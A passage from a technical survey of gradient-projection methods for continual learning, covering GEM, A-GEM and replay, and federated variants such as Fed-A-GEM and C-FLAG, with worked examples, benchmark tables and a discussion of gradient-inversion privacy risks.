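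|---|---|---|
| Update | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Task 1 loss | +1 | 0 |
| Task 2 loss | −3 | −2 |
| Average of the two old losses | −1 | −1 |
| New task loss | −1 | −0.5 |

Both updates lower the average old loss by the same amount. GEM protects task 1 but loses half the progress on the new task. With the margin of 0.5, GEM's update would be $(1.5, 1.5)$, which still leaves task 1 unchanged but triples the gain on task 2.

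Random sampling of the reference batch can affect whether A-GEM projects the gradient. If a fraction $p$ of the batch comes from task 1, the reference gradient is roughly $(3 - 4p, 1)$, and A-GEM projects only when $p > 3/4$.

### A-GEM on the two-parameter example

The two-weight model from the previous section starts at $(2, 0)$, where the old loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$ is zero, and trains on the new loss $\tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2$. Suppose the buffer gives the old gradient exactly and $\eta = 0.1$.

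The reference gradient is zero at the start, so A-GEM takes the same first step as plain gradient descent, to $(1.8, 0)$, where the old loss is 0.02. The gradients there, $g = (1.8, 0)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (-0.2, -0.2)$, conflict, so A-GEM projects $g$ to $g + 4.5\, g_{\text{ref}} = (0.9, -0.9)$ and moves the model to $(1.71, 0.09)$.

From here on, each step keeps $w_1 + w_2$ at 1.8 and shrinks $w_1$ by 5%. Training ends near $(0, 1.8)$, where the new loss is about zero and the old loss is 0.02, compared with an old loss of 2 under plain gradient descent. Training is slower than with plain descent, which shrinks $w_1$ by 10% per step.

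The remaining increase in the old loss comes entirely from the unconstrained first step and equals $2\eta^2$, which would be 0.5 with $\eta = 0.5$. A-GEM never reverses this increase, because its constraint prevents further increases but does not require a decrease. GEM's margin would reverse it. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\eta$ still 0.1, each projected step closes 10% of the gap between $w_1 + w_2$ and 2, and the model ends at $(0, 2)$.

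With replay, which follows the average of the old and new gradients, the old loss climbs to about 0.16 after 16 steps, falls below 0.02 after nearly 80, and goes to zero as the model approaches $(0, 2)$. In this example, A-GEM harms the old task less during training, but replay reaches a better final solution.

### The experiments of 2017 and 2018

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes and showed the network each task's 2,500 training images once. The network had a separate output layer for each task (the task-incremental setting), so guessing scores 20%. GEM reached a final average accuracy of 48.7% with 200 stored examples in total, or two per class, 57.9% with 1,280, 63.3% with 2,560 and 65.4% with 5,120. Over the same range, iCaRL, an earlier method that stores examples and classifies by comparison with them, improved only from 43.6% to 50.8%.

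On 20 rotated-digit tasks, GEM reached 86% accuracy after one pass over the data, compared with 53% for a network with no protection and 83% for one trained on shuffled data from all tasks. Its backward transfer was +5 points. However, each task had only 1,000 training examples, and GEM stored 5,120 in total, about a quarter of its training data.

Chaudhry and colleagues compared GEM with A-GEM under a stricter protocol. They tuned each method on three tasks and then trained it in a single pass through 17 others.

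| | Permuted MNIST accuracy | Training time | Split CIFAR-100 accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 47.9% | 186 s | 42.9% | 105 s |
| GEM | 89.5% | 3,442 s | 61.2% | 5,238 s |
| A-GEM | 89.1% | 477 s | 62.3% | 449 s |
| All tasks together | 95.3% | – | 68.3% | – |

GEM and A-GEM reach the same accuracy, within the variation between runs. The paper describes A-GEM as about 100 times faster than GEM, but the measured training times differ by a factor of 7 on MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-100. Subtracting the time for plain training raises these factors only to about 11 and 15.

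A-GEM needs less computation than GEM partly because it projects gradients less often. As tasks accumulated, GEM's constraints were violated at almost every step, while the number of violations in A-GEM levelled off much lower. A variant that checked one randomly chosen past task at each step reached only 56.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so checking the average over past tasks worked better than checking a single task.

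### What the constraints leave unprotected

GEM's guarantee that an update will not increase the loss on past tasks holds only to first order and only at the current weights. Its original optimization problem limits each old loss to its value at the end of the previous task, but its update rule compares each step only with the weights just before it. Small increases from curvature can therefore add up, and the rule does not correct them.

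The optimiser can also undo the projection. Tekmen and colleagues project the gradient and then pass it to AdamW, an optimiser that adds momentum and rescales each weight's step separately, so the final step may violate constraints that the projected gradient satisfied.

The constraints cover only the stored examples, which may represent the old task poorly. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues tested this in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019). They trained a network on upright digits to about 85% accuracy, stored ten of those digits, one per class, and then trained it on digits rotated by 90 degrees. After 20,000 examples of the new task, the A-GEM network still classified all ten stored digits correctly but got only 33% of the old task's test digits right. Replay with the same buffer also ended at 33%, so the weakness here was the buffer, not how the learner used it.

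A-GEM's single constraint also doesn't protect each task individually. On CIFAR-100, Chaudhry and colleagues found that the worst-hit task lost 5 points of accuracy on its stored examples under GEM and 15 points under A-GEM. On test images, the losses were 14 and 15 points, so GEM's extra protection for each task hardly extended beyond the examples in the buffer.

### Simple replay often does better

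Lopez-Paz and Ranzato chose constraints because they thought that training directly on a small buffer would obviously lead to overfitting. The 2019 study of tiny memories tested that assumption with a simple replay method, which trained the network on ten new examples and ten buffer examples at each step. Replay therefore always follows the average of $g$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$, whereas A-GEM uses $g_{\text{ref}}$ only to remove the component of $g$ that conflicts with it.

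With one stored example per class on Split CIFAR-100, A-GEM reached 54.9% accuracy and replay with a class-balanced buffer reached 56.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. With 13 per class, A-GEM reached 63.1%, class-balanced replay 64.3%, and replay from a uniform random sample of everything seen so far 68.5%, about the same as training on all tasks together.

The gap was much wider on a benchmark of 200 bird species. Storing ten examples per class instead of one raised balanced replay from 65.0% to 75.5%, while A-GEM stayed at about 62%. Replay was also faster than A-GEM. On CIFAR-100, replay took 116 seconds, A-GEM took 230, and training with no protection against forgetting took 87.

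With replay, the network memorises the buffer. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that this does little harm because training on the new task acts as a regulariser and keeps the network from overfitting the stored examples. In their rotated-digit test, training on the ten stored digits alone cut accuracy on the old task from 85% to 40%. Adding data from a similar new task improved accuracy on the old one, but when the new digits were rotated by 90 degrees, accuracy ended at about 30%, worse than with the stored digits alone. A-GEM, by contrast, underfitted even the stored digits early in training. After 1,000 new examples, it classified 73% of the stored digits correctly and had 52% accuracy on the old task, compared with 69% for replay.

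Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, extended the comparison to all three test settings and trained for longer, with 50 passes over each CIFAR-10 task. They argue that earlier papers found gains over replay because they limited training to about 1,000 examples per task, which rewards learning quickly from few examples and so mixes this skill with resistance to forgetting. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the final average accuracy with 200 and with 5,120 stored examples.

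| Benchmark | Setting | No protection | A-GEM | GEM | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | class-incremental | 19.6% | 20.0%, 22.0% | 25.5%, 25.3% | 44.8%, 82.5% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | task-incremental | 61.0% | 83.9%, 90.1% | 90.4%, 95.6% | 91.2%, 97.0% |
| Permuted MNIST | domain-incremental | 40.7% | 66.4%, 73.3% | 66.9%, 87.4% | 72.4%, 89.9% |
| Rotated MNIST | domain-incremental | 67.7% | 81.9%, 80.2% | 80.8%, 88.6% | 85.0%, 93.5% |

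A-GEM clearly reduces forgetting when the model is told at test time which task each example belongs to. In the class-incremental setting, it barely improves on training with no protection against forgetting, and 25 times as much memory adds two points. A plausible explanation, as in the two-parameter example, is that the first steps on a new task push the network toward the new classes while the reference gradient is still close to zero, and that A-GEM then prevents further damage without repairing the earlier damage.

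Buzzega and colleagues' method, dark experience replay, stores the network's raw outputs with each example and penalises later changes to them. A version that also trains on the stored labels reached 64.9% accuracy with 200 stored examples in the class-incremental test, 20 points above plain replay. They also tested methods on a stream of rotating digits with no clear boundaries between tasks. As the buffer grew across three sizes, replay's accuracy on this stream rose from 49% to 75%, while a version of A-GEM adapted to such streams stayed at 28–29%.

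### Combining replay with projection

Projection might have an advantage during training that final accuracy doesn't show. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every update and found that accuracy on old tasks drops sharply when a new task begins, then partly recovers. They call this the stability gap. On a 20-task split of Mini-ImageNet, replay ended with an average accuracy of 32.9%, but the old tasks' lowest accuracies during training averaged 0.5%.

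De Lange and colleagues attribute replay's temporary drop to the gradient on old examples, which is almost zero when a new task starts because the network has already learned them. It grows only after the first updates have made the network worse on those examples, as in the two-parameter example. GEM should be less affected, since its constraints depend on the angle between gradients and not on their size. But on split MNIST its temporary drop was considerably larger than replay's, and De Lange and colleagues do not fully explain why.

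Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, replied that GEM and A-GEM under-use the old examples in their buffers. Both methods minimise only the loss on the new task and use the old examples only to constrain the update. Hess and colleagues proposed minimising a weighted average of the new and replayed losses, as replay does, and applying the projection to the gradient of that average. They preregistered the experiments. The table shows final average accuracy when the network made several passes over each task.

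| Benchmark | Replay | Replay with A-GEM's projection | Replay with GEM's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 91.9% | 91.8% | 93.7% |
| Domain-incremental CIFAR-100 | 48.6% | 48.6% | 23.9% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 22.8% | 22.4% | 7.1% |
| Split Mini-ImageNet | 16.9% | 16.9% | 4.7% |

A-GEM's projection made no real difference to final accuracy or to the temporary drop. GEM's projection helped on rotated digits but did serious harm on natural images. Hess and colleagues trace part of the difference between GEM and A-GEM to one of GEM's hyperparameters, presumably the margin, which A-GEM does not have.

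A-GEM's projection probably matters so little here because the combined gradient already includes the old gradient. On task $t$ the combined gradient is $\tfrac{1}{t} g + (1 - \tfrac{1}{t}) g_{\text{old}}$, which conflicts with $g_{\text{old}}$ only if $g \cdot g_{\text{old}} < -(t-1)\,\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2$. This can happen just after a task switch, when $g_{\text{old}}$ is small, but the condition becomes harder to meet as $g_{\text{old}}$ grows and tasks accumulate. In one version of the experiment, with a single pass over the domain-incremental CIFAR-100 tasks, the projection never took effect.

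These results support half of the reply. Training on the old examples accounts for most of replay's advantage over A-GEM, but A-GEM's projection adds little once a learner trains on those examples.

### Single-learner work in 2025 and 2026

The stability gap, a temporary drop in performance on past tasks, remains an open problem. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) found it in reinforcement learning agents even when they had complete access to past tasks. A perfect buffer therefore would not remove the drop, so methods that change the path of training could still help.

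Small buffers also lead to lasting forgetting, a separate and often larger problem. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports that, in replay experiments with 1,000 stored examples, the temporary drop was visible on split and rotated MNIST, but lasting forgetting outweighed it on harder image benchmarks, including split CIFAR-10. A reference gradient computed from the same buffer would represent the old tasks just as poorly.

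For language models, much recent work concerns when to replay past data. *FOREVER* (2026) schedules replay by how far the weights have moved, because the same number of training steps can change them by very different amounts. *MSSR* (2026) lengthens the intervals between replays as the model becomes more stable. It also notes that most tests of replay methods are small or short, so the value of these methods for large language models is still unclear.

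A-GEM is still used as a baseline. *SLE-FNO* (2026) includes a version for Fourier neural operators, a type of network for modelling physical systems. This version chooses its stored examples by clustering, to make them more representative, and projects an update only when it would raise the loss on those examples.

Tekmen and colleagues applied GEM to the language model GPT-2. They froze its 355 million weights and trained only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the network's layers, which made the gradients that GEM stores and compares much shorter. The model classified news stories in three stages with different mixes of topics. Exact GEM reached 77.45%, A-GEM 76.01%, and a version of GEM that solves the dual approximately, with a few gradient steps, 77.41%. One projection took about 2 seconds for exact GEM, 2 milliseconds for the approximate version and 0.2 milliseconds for A-GEM.

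Tekmen and colleagues call the approximate version "decisively more accurate" than A-GEM. The difference is 1.4 points over five runs, and the standard deviation between runs was 1.8 points for A-GEM and about 3.3 for the other two methods. Forgetting was nearly the same for all three, at 10 or 11 points. The evidence is better for the saving in time than for any gain in accuracy, and the experiment did not include replay, the method that most often outperforms A-GEM.

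## Fed-A-GEM: one reference gradient shared by all clients

A-GEM works because the learner that holds the old examples also takes the training step. In federated learning, each client holds only its own old examples, while the global model changes by the average of all clients' updates. A client that runs A-GEM by itself can therefore protect only what the model learned from that client's examples. In Fed-A-GEM, Dai and colleagues have every client check its updates against one reference gradient, which the clients compute together.

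### Two clients that pass their own tests

Suppose clients A and B have equal weight and each takes one step of gradient descent. The gradients of the loss on their old data are $r_A = (1, 0)$ and $r_B = (0, 1)$. The gradients on their new data are $g_A = (1, -3)$ and $g_B = (-2, 1)$.

If each client runs A-GEM with its own buffer, A finds $g_A \cdot r_A = 1$ and B finds $g_B \cdot r_B = 1$, so neither changes its gradient. The server averages the two gradients to $(-0.5, -1)$. The gradient of the average old loss is $\bar r = (0.5, 0.5)$, and its inner product with the server's average is $-0.75$, so the step raises the old loss. The inner product is negative because of the cross terms, $g_A \cdot r_B = -3$ and $g_B \cdot r_A = -2$, which neither client can compute without the other's old data.

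Both clients now test their gradients against $\bar r$. The inner products are $-1$ for A and $-0.5$ for B, so both clients project. Since $\bar r \cdot \bar r = 0.5$, A adds $2\bar r$ to its gradient and gets $(2, -2)$, and B adds $\bar r$ and gets $(-1.5, 1.5)$. Their average is $(0.25, -0.25)$. The table gives the first-order change in each loss, in units of the learning rate.

| | Separate A-GEM | Shared reference |
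|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradient | (−0.5, −1) | (0.25, −0.25) |
| A's old loss | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| B's old loss | +1 | +0.25 |
| Average old loss | +0.75 | 0 |
| Average new loss | −1.25 | −0.125 |

The shared reference stops the average old loss from rising, and the step still lowers the new loss. However, the step is only about a third as long and makes a tenth of the progress on the new task. B's old loss still rises because, as in A-GEM, a single constraint protects only the average.

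Dai and colleagues made the same comparison on split CIFAR-100 with ten clients, in the task-incremental setting. Final average accuracy was 63.8% when each client ran A-GEM separately, 74.7% with the shared reference gradient, and 74.8% with both. Local A-GEM recomputes its reference gradient for every batch, while the shared one stays fixed for a whole round. In this test, using a gradient that covered every client's past tasks helped more than using an up-to-date gradient that covered only one client's.

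### One round of the algorithm

Each round of Fed-A-GEM adds a projection to local training and a second exchange with the server:

1. Each client starts from the global model $w$ and the current reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$. In the very first round there is no reference gradient, so clients train without projection.
2. For each batch of new data, the client computes the gradient $g$. If $g \cdot g_{\text{ref}} < 0$, it applies A-GEM's projection to get $\tilde g$, and otherwise $\tilde g = g$.
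3. The client takes the step $w \leftarrow w - \eta \tilde g$ and offers the batch's examples to its buffer.
4. The server averages the clients' models with secure aggregation and sends the new global model back.
5. Each client draws random examples from its buffer and computes the gradient of their loss at the new global model.
6. The server averages these buffer gradients, again with secure aggregation. The result is $g_{\text{ref}}$ for the next round.

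In step 5, all clients have to compute their buffer gradients at the same model $w$, so that the mean of these gradients is the gradient of the clients' average buffer loss at $w$, which the method tries to protect. The mean of gradients computed at ten different local models would not be the gradient of any single loss. Dai and colleagues weight every client's buffer gradient equally, and they note that if buffer sizes differed, clients with larger buffers could bias the model.

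The client fills its buffer by reservoir sampling, which keeps a uniform random sample of a stream without knowing how long the stream will be. The first $M$ examples go straight into a buffer of size $M$. After that, the $n$-th example enters with probability $M/n$ and replaces a randomly chosen stored one. Every example seen so far then has the same chance, $M/n$, of being in the buffer. To see this by induction, suppose the chance was $M/(n-1)$ before the $n$-th example arrived. That example evicts any particular stored one with probability $\frac{M}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{M} = \frac{1}{n}$, so the chance becomes

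$$\frac{M}{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{M}{n}.$$

This procedure needs no signal that a new task has begun, unlike several rival methods, including that of Dong and colleagues. If tasks are the same size, a 200-example buffer holds about 100 examples of each task after two tasks and about 20 of each after ten. Dai and colleagues also ran a version of split CIFAR-100 in which clients could be on different tasks in the same round. In that setting, adding the shared reference gradient to local A-GEM raised task-incremental accuracy from 69.4% to 77.7%.

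Clients store examples as they train, so the reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ reflects all clients' data from both past and current tasks. Even during the first task, a client whose batch gradient conflicts with $g_{\text{ref}}$ drops the part of its update that would raise the loss on the pooled buffers. This limits client drift, so some of Fed-A-GEM's gain may come from less drift rather than less forgetting between tasks. The published experiments do not separate the two effects.

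Fed-A-GEM can be added to other methods because it changes only the gradient a client is about to apply. With dark experience replay, the client computes the gradient of the new loss plus the penalty on changed outputs, then projects it. With local A-GEM, the client projects twice, first against its own buffer gradient and then against the shared gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$. The second projection can undo some of the first because it adds a multiple of $g_{\text{ref}}$. If $g_{\text{ref}}$ conflicts with the client's own buffer gradient, the final update may too.

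### Why the protection survives averaging

The vectors that have a non-negative inner product with a fixed $g_{\text{ref}}$ form a half-space. Adding two such vectors, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another vector in the same half-space. If the clients use plain gradient descent, local training and server averaging only add the projected gradients and multiply them by positive numbers, so the combined gradient stays in the half-space.

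To write this out, let client $k$ take $S_k$ local steps with projected gradients $\tilde g_{k,1}, \dots, \tilde g_{k,S_k}$. Its change in weights is $\Delta_k = -\eta \sum_s \tilde g_{k,s}$. The server averages these changes with weights $p_k \ge 0$, so the global model changes by $\Delta = \sum_k p_k \Delta_k$. Then

$$g_{\text{ref}} \cdot \Delta = -\eta \sum_k p_k \sum_s g_{\text{ref}} \cdot \tilde g_{k,s} \le 0,$$

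because every term in the double sum is zero or positive. To first order, the average buffer loss does not rise. Batches that conflicted contribute exactly zero, and batches that agreed with the reference lower the loss. The argument holds for any number of clients, any number of local steps and any non-negative weights. It fails for separate A-GEM because each client then stays inside a different half-space, and a sum of vectors from different half-spaces can lie outside all of them, as $(-0.5, -1)$ does in the example.

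The choice of optimiser can break this guarantee. Momentum preserves it if a client restarts momentum every round, since the accumulated step is a positive combination of gradients that all satisfy the same constraint. If the client carries momentum over from an earlier round, or the server adds its own, the step includes gradients that clients projected against an older reference. As with GEM, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately can break the guarantee in a single step. For example, client A's projected gradient $(2, -2)$ has a zero inner product with the reference $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the optimiser halves the first entry, the step direction becomes $(1, -2)$ and the inner product is $-0.5$. Weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, can also push against the reference if the client applies it after projecting.

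ResNet-18, the image network in the CIFAR experiments, keeps running averages of its layers' activations, which are not updated by gradients. Clients update these averages from their own data, and the server averages the results. The argument does not cover their effect on old tasks.

The guarantee also covers only the buffers used to compute the reference gradient, and it holds only near the model at which the clients computed it (the next section covers how far they move from that model in a round). When only some clients take part in a round, the reference gradient leaves out the other clients' buffers. In a test with 50 clients, a random half of which took part in each round, Fed-A-GEM still raised task-incremental accuracy on split CIFAR-100 from 43.9% to 65.8%. That is a gain of 22 points, compared with 27 points when there were ten clients and all of them took part in every round.

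### Which parts of the design matter

Dai and colleagues varied how a client uses the reference gradient, and whether it uses it for every batch or only for batches whose gradients conflict with it. The table gives task-incremental accuracy on split CIFAR-100, where FedAvg with no protection against forgetting scores 47.7%.

| What the client does with $g$ | Only on conflict | Always |
|---|---|---|
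| Project (Fed-A-GEM) | 74.7% | 34.0% |
| Project, then restore the original length | 73.6% | 33.0% |
| Average $g$ with $g_{\text{ref}}$ | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| Rotate $g$ toward $g_{\text{ref}}$ | 39.0% | 36.2% |

Projecting every batch is worse than not projecting at all. When $g$ has a positive inner product with the reference gradient, projection removes the component of $g$ that would lower the loss on all the data seen so far. The model can then improve only in directions that leave this pooled loss unchanged.

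The poor result for averaging is surprising because replay, which follows an average of old and new gradients, usually beat projection in the single-learner experiments. The likely reason is that replay recomputes the old gradient at each step, while here a client would add the same vector throughout a round. The run had about 160,000 batches in total, or about 80 per client per round. Adding a fixed vector 80 times keeps pushing the model in a direction that was right only at the start. Projection is less affected because it only cancels part of a step the client would take anyway. The test therefore supports projection over other uses of a reference gradient that clients refresh once per round, but it does not show that projection beats replay.

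Restoring the gradient's original length after projection lowers task-incremental accuracy by about one point, which is close to the variation between runs. It lowers class-incremental accuracy more, from 17.1% to 12.3%. The longer steps along the remaining directions may do more damage through curvature, which the projection does not account for.

The team also let clients skip some projections at random. The table shows accuracy by the share of conflicting batches whose gradients clients projected.

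| Share projected | Task-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.7% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 54.9% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 67.9% | 8.9% |
| 80% | 72.7% | 10.4% |
| 100% | 74.7% | 17.1% |

In the task-incremental setting, half the projections produce three quarters of the gain. In the class-incremental setting, most of the gain comes from the last fifth of the projections, so a small share of uncorrected steps seems enough to make the network assign old images to new classes.

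How clients choose which examples to store matters about as much as projection. With reservoir sampling, Fed-A-GEM reached 74.7%. With a sliding window, which keeps only the newest examples, it reached 46.2%, slightly below FedAvg. A client on this benchmark receives about 500 images per task on average, so a 200-image window loses all its old examples before the client finishes its first pass over a new task, and the reference gradient then reflects only the current task. When each new example replaced a random stored one, Fed-A-GEM reached 54.8%. Under that rule, an old example has only about an 8% chance of surviving 500 arrivals.

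These tests are good evidence that the reference gradient has to represent old tasks and that clients should not change gradients that already agree with it. But all of the tests used one dataset, so the size of each effect may differ on others.

### Running time, memory and communication

Fed-A-GEM adds little computation. On split CIFAR-100, FedAvg took 4,069 seconds and Fed-A-GEM took 293 seconds (7.2%) longer. Computing the reference gradient in each of the 200 rounds took 49 seconds in total. Projection took the other 244 seconds, because clients projected 109,471 batches, or 68% of the total. Dai and colleagues measured this on a workstation with eight graphics processors, so the figures leave out the time that real devices would spend sending data over a network.

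A conflict rate of 68% is high, since only about half of new gradients would conflict with the reference if their directions were random. The excess suggests a systematic conflict between reducing the loss on a client's batch and reducing it on the pooled buffers.

A buffer of 200 CIFAR images takes up only about 0.6 megabytes, since each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colours. In the same tests, accuracy on the first task held steady throughout training as long as each client stored at least 100 examples. Dai and colleagues still list the buffer as a limitation, because some devices may be unable to keep any past data.

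The main drawback is communication. The reference gradient has one entry for each weight, or about 11 million numbers for ResNet-18. At the usual precision this takes 45 megabytes, roughly 70 times the size of the buffer it summarises. Each round, every client uploads a buffer gradient and downloads the reference gradient in addition to exchanging models, which doubles the traffic. The client also cannot compute its buffer gradient until the new global model arrives, which adds a second exchange to every round. This could be awkward for phones that drop in and out of training.

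To compare the methods with equal communication, Dai and colleagues ran Fed-A-GEM with fewer rounds per task. The normal schedule has 20 rounds per task, and Fed-A-GEM gets ten when its traffic matches FedAvg's. The paper doesn't include the result for permuted MNIST at half of FedAvg's traffic, but it appears in *FedGP*, an earlier draft by Dai, Chen and colleagues that used a different name for the method.

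| Benchmark | Setting | FedAvg | 2× traffic | Equal traffic | 0.5× | 0.2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | domain-incremental | 68.0% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 76.1% | 70.6% |
| Permuted MNIST | domain-incremental | 27.5% | 35.9% | 35.0% | 29.8% | 15.5% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | task-incremental | 70.6% | 80.8% | 78.8% | 66.9% | 59.8% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | class-incremental | 17.4% | 18.0% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 13.4% |
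| Split CIFAR-100 | task-incremental | 47.7% | 74.7% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 59.3% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | class-incremental | 8.8% | 17.1% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 13.6% |

At equal traffic, Fed-A-GEM beats FedAvg in five of the six tests, and on task-incremental split CIFAR-100 its accuracy is less than a point below that of the full schedule. At half the traffic, it falls behind on both versions of split CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues' conclusion that their gains come without extra communication holds for the shortened schedules, but the main accuracy results all come from runs with double the traffic.

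### What buffers and shared gradients can reveal

Fed-A-GEM keeps old examples on the client that collected them, but it adds a second message, a gradient that depends on private data. A gradient inversion attack tries to reconstruct training examples from such a gradient. The attacker starts with a random guess at the data, computes the gradient that the guess would produce on the known model, and adjusts the guess until its gradient matches the one that was sent.

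Sometimes an input can be recovered from gradients without a search. If a unit in a network's first layer outputs zero for negative inputs, and only one example in the batch activates it, the gradient of the unit's weights is that example's input multiplied by some number, and the gradient of its bias is the same number. With an input of $(3, 5)$ and a multiplier of 0.2, the gradients are $(0.6, 1.0)$ and 0.2, and dividing the first by the second returns $(3, 5)$ exactly. If several examples activate the unit, the division gives only a mixture of their inputs.

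Client data is probably easier to reconstruct from the buffer gradient than from the model update. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, compared the main types of attack and found that matching gradients becomes harder with larger batches, larger images and better-trained models. They also found that ordinary FedAvg offers some protection by itself, because a client sends the result of many steps. A Fed-A-GEM client also sends its buffer gradient, which is a single gradient computed at a model the server knows exactly, as most attacks assume. Computing each gradient on the whole buffer rather than a small sample should make reconstruction harder, but it would also take more computation.

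A stored example may also stay in the buffer for hundreds of rounds, and the server would receive gradients computed from it on a different version of the model each time. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that accumulate leakage over several rounds and attacks that recover text.

Researchers disagree about how often such attacks would work in practice, and the answer depends on what the server is willing to do. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, concluded that the attacks have inherent limits against practical local training. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct data from what it receives. They found reconstruction improbable for modern image classifiers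 and object detectors, even from a single image. They excluded attackers that have a generative model of similar data and left open whether the result holds for other kinds of data.

That gap matters in medicine, where much of the data is in tables. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The privacy regulator concluded that the local models might expose sensitive information through gradient inversion, and the project did not continue. The regulator has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that participants assess the risks.

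A malicious server can go further by choosing the model it sends out. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind that recovered exact records from large batches of tabular data and can certify when a reconstruction is correct. The attack assumes that each client returns one gradient from its full batch, which is close to what a Fed-A-GEM client sends in step 5. It also assumes that clients accept the model without checking it. Guo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because clients can detect the tampering, so the risk depends partly on whether clients check the model.

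Dai and colleagues rely on secure aggregation, which fits Fed-A-GEM well because the server needs only the average of the buffer gradients. Secure aggregation was designed to keep individual updates private without reducing the model's accuracy (*The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, 2026). The average can still leak information about individual clients. In *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022) derived bounds for the case in which clients send single gradients, and found that the leakage about one user falls linearly as the number of users grows. They also found that leakage rose with the number of training rounds. The ten clients in most Fed-A-GEM experiments therefore provide much less privacy than thousands would. With only two clients, each could work out the other's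 buffer gradient from the average and its own.

These bounds describe average leakage and guarantee nothing in the worst case, as *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) points out. Secure aggregation also protects each round separately, and *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) shows that a server can single out individual models by combining rounds. For example, if clients A, B and C take part in one round and only A and B in the next, subtracting the two sums gives an estimate of C's contribution, as long as the others have changed little. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that a malicious server can get around the protocol within a single round by sending different models to different clients.

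None of these studies tested Fed-A-GEM. The *FedGP* draft announced a measurement of its leakage, but the version Dai and colleagues published in 2025 does not include one. For future work, they suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's influence. The noise would interfere with projection. If clients add it to their model updates, the updates can leave the half-space that protects old tasks. If they add it to the buffer gradients, all clients still share one reference, but it no longer points exactly along the gradient of the old loss.

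## Reference gradients that go out of date during local training

In Fed-A-GEM, clients compute the shared reference gradient at the global model. Each client then checks about 80 batches per round against this gradient while its own model moves away from the global one. The reference gradient also averages over all past tasks, so a client can't tell which of them an update would harm. Two later methods also use shared buffer gradients. C-FLAG applies the shared gradient only once per round, while FEDGRIT keeps a separate gradient for each past task and corrects it as the client's model moves.

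### What a stale gradient misses

Suppose one client uses Fed-A-GEM to train the two-weight model from earlier sections on the new loss $\tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2$, taking ten local steps per round with $\eta = 0.1$. The model starts at $(2, 0)$, where the old loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$ and its gradient are both zero. The reference gradient is therefore zero for the whole round, and no step conflicts with it. After ten steps the model is at about $(0.70, 0)$ and the old loss is 0.85.

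The conflict shows up in the next round's reference gradient, and projection then holds $w_1 + w_2$ at 0.70 but doesn't repair the earlier damage. Training ends near $(0, 0.70)$ with an old loss of 0.85, compared with 0.02 if the client recomputes the reference gradient before every step.

The error grows quickly with the amount of local training. If a client takes $S$ similar steps in the same direction, the first-order change in the old loss grows in proportion to $S$, but the curvature term grows with $S^2$. Fed-A-GEM's projection controls only the first-order change, so it does not limit the curvature term, which is 6,400 times larger after 80 steps than after one.

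*Historical Gradient Reconstruction for Adaptive Federated Continual Learning*, which introduces FEDGRIT, measures this staleness directly. It compares the shared gradients with gradients recomputed from the same stored examples at the clients' current models. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, was 0.22 at round 2 of the fourth task and 0.56 at round 48, even though clients took only three local steps per round. The low early value fits the two-weight example, because gradients on old tasks are small just after a task switch and a few steps can change their direction completely.

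### C-FLAG: one memory step per round

Keshri, Shah and Prasad (2024), in *On the Convergence of Continual Federated Learning Using Incrementally Aggregated Gradients*, proposed C-FLAG, which they presented at the AISTATS conference in 2025. Each client trains on its current data for $E$ local steps and takes a single step on past data. A round goes as follows:

1. Each client computes two gradients at the global model, one on its buffer and one on all its current data, and sends both to the server.
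2. The server averages each kind and sends back the averages, $g_{\text{ref}}$ for the buffers and $g_{\text{cur}}$ for the current data.
3. Each client takes $E$ local steps. At every step it adds a fixed correction, $g_{\text{cur}}$ minus its own current-data gradient from step 1, to its latest local gradient.
4. The client adds one step along $-g_{\text{ref}}$, chooses learning rates for the two parts, and sends the result to the server for averaging.

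The correction in step 3 counteracts client drift. In the earlier example with losses $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - 10)^2$ and $2w^2$, FedAvg with full local training ended at $w = 5$, although the average loss is lowest at $w = 2$. At $w = 2$ the clients' gradients are $-8$ and $8$, which average to zero. The correction adds $8$ to the first and $-8$ to the second, so neither client moves.

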